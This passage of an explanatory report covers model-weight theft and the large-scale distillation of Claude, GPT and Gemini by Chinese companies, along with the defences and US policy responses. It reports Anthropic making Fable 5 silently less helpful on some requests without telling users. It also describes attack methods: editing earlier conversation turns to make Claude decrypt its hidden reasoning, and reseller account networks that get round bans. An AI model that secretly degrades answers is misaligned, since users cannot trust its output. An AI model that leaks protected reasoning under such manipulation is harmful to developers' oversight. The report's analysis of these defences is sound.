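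Google weighs stronger security against its "costs to innovation". It recommends only SL2+ for a model that is very good at cyberattacks, even though such a model might interest a powerful state. It thinks automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security would probably not justify those costs. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends SL4 despite them.

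Both companies emphasise that one developer's security achieves little if its competitors are careless. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that paused alone might fall behind.

A rough calculation supports the emphasis on the whole industry. If five developers have equally capable models, and each has an 85 per cent chance of keeping its weights safe for two years, the chance that all five succeed is about 44 per cent. This assumes that their chances are independent, which would be less true if they all used software with the same flaw.

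The argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because a thief could not get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic's policy makes an exception for this case. If the company has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It would drop this requirement once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

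### Why a leak is permanent

A thief can keep stolen weights secret. A government that had spent years getting them would probably want to keep them from its rivals, and as long as it succeeded, the theft would benefit only one new user. But the thief would have to guard the file as carefully as the developer should have, because a leak from either of them would make it available to everyone else.

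Once the public could download a model, its developer could not make it private again by improving security, and RAND saw no value in protecting particular copies of it. The developer could win back customers by releasing a better model, but if the old model could help someone make a weapon, it would still be able to after the new release.

An unlicensed Z80 manufacturer could supply only as many chips as its fab could make. When Erfurt's dies stopped arriving in the former Soviet Union, Angstrem had to produce its own. Zilog could also find NEC, sue it and eventually license its production. A developer might reach a similar settlement with the first person to steal its model, but that would not retrieve copies already on other people's computers.

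## 2024–2026: Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still make a functional copy by distillation, training its own model on the original's answers. In 2026, American developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT and Gemini without permission on a huge scale.

### How one model learns from another

A copier first collects many questions about the skill it wants, such as fixing software. It sends them to the model it wants to copy, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then checks the answers, for instance by running any code to see whether it works, and throws out the bad ones. Finally, it trains another model, called the student, to reproduce the rest. The student has usually had its first stage of training already, so the copier doesn't have to teach it language from scratch.

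A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. Suppose the teacher has written "To fix this error, first" and gives "check" a probability of 70 per cent, "run" 20 per cent and "open" 10 per cent. A copier that can see these probabilities can train the student to match all three at once, by minimising:

*gap* = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

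Here *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The gap is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text. The copier then has to minimise a different quantity:

*loss* = −Σ ln *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

Here *x* is the question, *yₜ* is the token the teacher wrote at step *t*, and the sum covers every token of every saved answer. If the teacher wrote "check" and the student gave it a probability of 50 per cent, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. Raising the probability to 70 per cent cuts this to 0.36.

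With unlimited answers, both methods would push the student towards the same probabilities, but text reveals only one pick at a time. If the copier repeated the same step 100 times, its estimate of the 20 per cent probability of "run" would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and it would need 1,600 repeats to reduce the error to 1 point. Copiers generally ask different questions instead, and they need many of them.

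The teacher can also grade several answers that the student has written. Further training then makes the student more likely to write the kind that scored well.

The closest parallel to distillation in the chip's history is buying a Z80 and studying it, since the copier starts from a product on sale, without the masks or the weights. However, a few samples were enough to copy the Z80, and Zilog could not track them after the sale. A distiller sees only the teacher model's behaviour and has to query it repeatedly, so the seller has many chances to notice.

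### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to pass for ordinary customers.

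The companies reached Anthropic's models through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

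The requests also give some idea of what each company wanted. MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

Anthropic had something to gain from the accusation because it competes with all three companies and campaigns for export controls. It described its evidence but did not publish the records. Other developers reported similar activity that month. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google and OpenAI are competitors too, but three separate reports are harder to dismiss than one.

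The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a copier gained. In an experiment for *TextSeal* (2026), training a small model on a larger one's reasoning for just 5,000 mathematics problems raised the small model's score on a school mathematics test by 10 to 15 per cent. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have been useful, even though they were a tiny part of the total.

### The government's accusation, and its dates

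In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement".

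The advisory's account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after R1's release and after the period the agencies give. At most three of the twelve models were available before R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini".

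The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 throughout 2025. If so, DeepSeek may well have copied the newer American models, but this would not explain the original R1, the model that made the company famous.

The dates also limit what Moonshot can have taken from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 by 10 June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about five weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is long enough to improve a model in the later stages of training. But the first stage alone takes weeks or months for a model of K3's size, so Moonshot must have done most of that stage without Fable 5.

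Some items on the agencies' list for Moonshot required no deception. One is GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

### What the accused say, and how much distillation explains

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed reported them. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar charge in a memo to federal agencies, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. By September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

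A company could have distilled American models and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit from distillation as the central question. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that Chinese companies committed large-scale fraud, but argues that distillation explains less of their progress than many people in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot independently developed its method for running many AI agents together. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

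Just Security's view that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" is compatible with Fedasiuk's. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" conflicts with Fedasiuk's view, and it is less convincing because the agencies muddle the dates for DeepSeek.

An experiment by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a copier can gain. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent, which means it solved about 43 fewer problems. Measuring the total gain from Claude's answers would also require training a student without any of them.

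American developers have now made distillation harder, which provides a larger test of how much Chinese progress depends on it. If that progress slows noticeably over the next year, distillation probably mattered a good deal, although tighter chip controls will make the cause difficult to identify.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and copiers want this text most of all. Anthropic gives programmers Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the programmers' software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Copiers discovered that by editing an earlier part of the conversation, they could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

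Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy. Claude's servers now check that nobody has changed the conversation before the encrypted reasoning. If someone has, the servers return an error or, if the programmer prefers, delete the reasoning and continue. The check covers new accounts on several recent models and every account on the two newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it again, which stops copiers from moving the reasoning they have collected to a new account after a ban.

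Anthropic also uses a two-stage detector, which it says wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that copiers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data.

OpenAI described similar defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November. Its testers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The company now also scans the instructions its models send to outside software, in case a copier has prompted the model to hide its reasoning there.

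These improvements are large, but each company measured its own. OpenAI's figure comes from attacks its testers thought of, and real copiers may think of others. Anthropic's figure covers real copiers, but only the extraction the company detects. Some copiers may have moved to less protected models, which is why Anthropic wants other developers and cloud companies to adopt the same measures. Martindale points out another gap: a copier can buy conversations other people have had with a model.

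These restrictions also burden honest customers. Programmers often shorten long conversations to save money, and software that does this may now need changes. O'Shei objects that people pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often shows the first sign that an AI agent working alone has gone wrong. Anthropic has also turned away paying customers. 许 reports that the company gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens. At Moonshot's price for K3, every trillion output tokens would bring in $15 million.

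### Traps in the answers

The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. This resembles the traps in the Z80, which copiers discovered only when their own version failed. The Z80's false transistors didn't affect how the genuine chip worked, so they did no harm to its buyers. An altered response, however, may reach an honest customer who has been wrongly suspected of copying.

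*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out two conditions that a good defence must meet. If *S* is the accuracy of a student trained on normal answers, *T* is the teacher's own accuracy, and *S′* and *T′* are the same figures with altered answers, then:

*S* − *S′* > *δ* and *T* − *T′* ≤ *ε*

The developer wants a large *δ* and a small *ε*. A hypothetical defence that cut the student's score from 70 to 50 per cent and the teacher's from 90 to 89 would achieve both.

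Users care about more than accuracy, though. An early method called antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities of the teacher's next token as it writes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases where the final answer was still correct but the reasoning contained meaningless fragments or drifted into another language. Such a model can meet both conditions and still be of little use to someone who wants to follow its reasoning. The paper proposes a replacement meant to keep the reasoning fluent.

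Obvious damage also warns the copier. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested alterations that are harder to detect and found that student models trained on them still performed worse than those trained on unaltered reasoning. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Zilog could hide a trap in an implant that no photograph would show, whereas someone copying a model can often test its answers by running the code or redoing the calculation. They can also discard a bad batch of answers without the month's wait for new wafers that a chip copier faced.

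Even an accurate detector can send most of its altered answers to honest customers if copiers are rare. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from a copier, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from copiers and 999 from honest customers. An honest customer whose request is blocked knows that something has gone wrong, but one who gets a subtly altered answer may rely on it.

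In June 2026 Anthropic announced one measure that is hidden in this way. It said that Fable 5 would be less effective at helping people develop competing models, and that users would not be able to tell when this was happening. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention. The measure is not aimed at distillation, and Anthropic's measures against distillation are visible to the user.

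### Finding the teacher's traces

A developer that cannot prevent distillation may still be able to prove afterwards that it happened. The Soviet Z80s can be traced to the East German U880 because they mishandle the OUTI instruction in the same way. A developer can deliberately plant a similar peculiarity as a watermark.

A simple watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" for the next token. The teacher slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on the text may pick up the same preference.

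Suppose that half of all tokens would be green by chance, and a suspected student's text is 51.5 per cent green. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that this happened by luck:

*probability* ≤ e^(−2*nd*²)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the excess, in this case 0.015. If the tokens are independent, the limit is about 1 per cent for 10,000 tokens and less than one in a billion billion for 100,000. A faint trace can therefore be strong evidence if there is enough text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses the same inequality to test for a mark designed to carry over into students. It develops the mark with a stand-in student because the developer can't know what the copier's model will look like.

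Experiments suggest that watermarks can survive distillation. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermarked teacher continued 40,000 short extracts from web pages, and a different kind of model trained on those continuations picked up the watermark. The test's false-alarm rate slightly exceeded its 1 per cent target on students that had learned from an unmarked teacher, so a developer has to check its test on models not trained on its watermarked text before accusing anyone. A watermark does not prevent copying. In *TextSeal*'s experiment, students learned about as much from watermarked reasoning as from ordinary reasoning.

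A copier could try to remove the watermark with more training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests this by training distilled models further on clean data, then looking for the watermark in their answers alone, which are all a developer can see of a competitor's hosted model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that watermarks also must be added before a model goes on sale and can make it less useful. Developers can instead look for traits that a teacher model passes on naturally, which is closer to what happened with OUTI.

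US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Even if he is right, a watermark shows that training text came from an American model, but not how the company got it. People post a lot of AI-written text online, and any developer that collects web pages will pick up some of it. To prove fraud, investigators would also need account records like the ones Anthropic says it has.

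### How far behind are the open models?

The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between them and the best closed models gives a rough idea of how long an ability takes to become available to everyone. The estimate is rough because the gap reflects the Chinese companies' own research as well as any copying.

In September 2026 the coding company Cognition launched SWE-2, a model it built by training Kimi K3 further. The table gives some of the scores from the comparison it published with the launch, in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

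| Coding test | Kimi K3 (open) | SWE-2 (built on K3) | Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The gap between K3 and the two closed models depends on the task. On the first three tests K3 is within ten points of both, and on one of them it beats Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4 it scores less than half what either of them does. Cognition published this result even though it had an interest in making K3 look good and its own model also did badly.

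The most recent comparison of how many months Chinese models trail American ones concerns hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that an American developer tested Zhipu's latest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, but anyone could use Zhipu's model, while Mythos Preview was not generally available.

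Because of this restriction, Zhipu could not have bought answers from Mythos Preview as an ordinary customer. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Zhipu must have either combined what it learned from weaker models with its own work, or got access to Mythos Preview through somebody who had it.

The whole lag in hacking ability is five months, less than the six to twelve months Zilog probably gained from the traps alone.

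The new defences against distillation have probably not gained as much time so far. Z.AI planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a source told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The company had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards may have delayed it by a month or two at most. The same source said the new limits on rented computing could push the release into 2027. DeepSeek has also been delayed, according to The News International (*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026).

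A month's delay matters more in AI than it did in the chip business, though. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, so a two-month delay would be a third of that interval. Z.AI has kept selling, and in the same week as the reports of its delay, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

### H.R. 8283 and the threat of sanctions

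On 15 April 2026, Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill against distillation, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, but it had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, arguing that the bill would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

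The bill would require the government to identify foreign companies that illicitly extract the abilities of closed American models, and to warn the models' owners. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the government would publish the companies' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". It could then impose sanctions on those companies or add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031 and affect very few people and companies.

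Putting a company on the Entity List might not do much to stop it from distilling models. Zhipu is already on the list, yet the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The list mainly stops a company from buying American goods and technology, and a distiller using a reseller's false accounts is already hiding its identity.

Sanctions that freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it would hurt more. Amazon, for example, could no longer pay Moonshot for the right to host K3, though anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them. Bessent threatened such sanctions in July, and China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported a Chinese warning within the week. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight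 Models* (2026).

Fedasiuk thinks the government should punish the fraud but keep distillation legal. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and would protect two or three large developers from everyone else. Congress made a similar distinction in 1984, when it protected chip layouts but allowed reverse engineering. H.R. 8283 is broadly consistent with this approach, since it targets illicit access.

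### The case for leaving open models alone

The dispute over Chinese open models concerns their users as well as their makers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Huang sells the chips that such models run on, but many companies that don't sell chips agree. Cognition says SWE-2 comes within a point of Fable 5.1 on one test and costs 64 per cent less. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* that treating open models as a danger that must be licensed and contained goes against free-market principles.

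The House committees agree that the models are popular because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. They object that Chinese state support keeps prices low, that companies will find it hard to switch later, and that anyone can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The last objection applies to open-weight models from any country.

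Some officials and advisers would rather leave it to developers to prevent distillation. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that developers' own defences reduced the need for the government to step in. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan, which relied largely on sharing information with developers, would worry China's AI companies.

Congress has so far focused on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. A clause in the Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from those through further training or distillation. That would probably include SWE-2. By the same definition, a Chinese model substantially distilled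 from Claude would count as derived from an American one.
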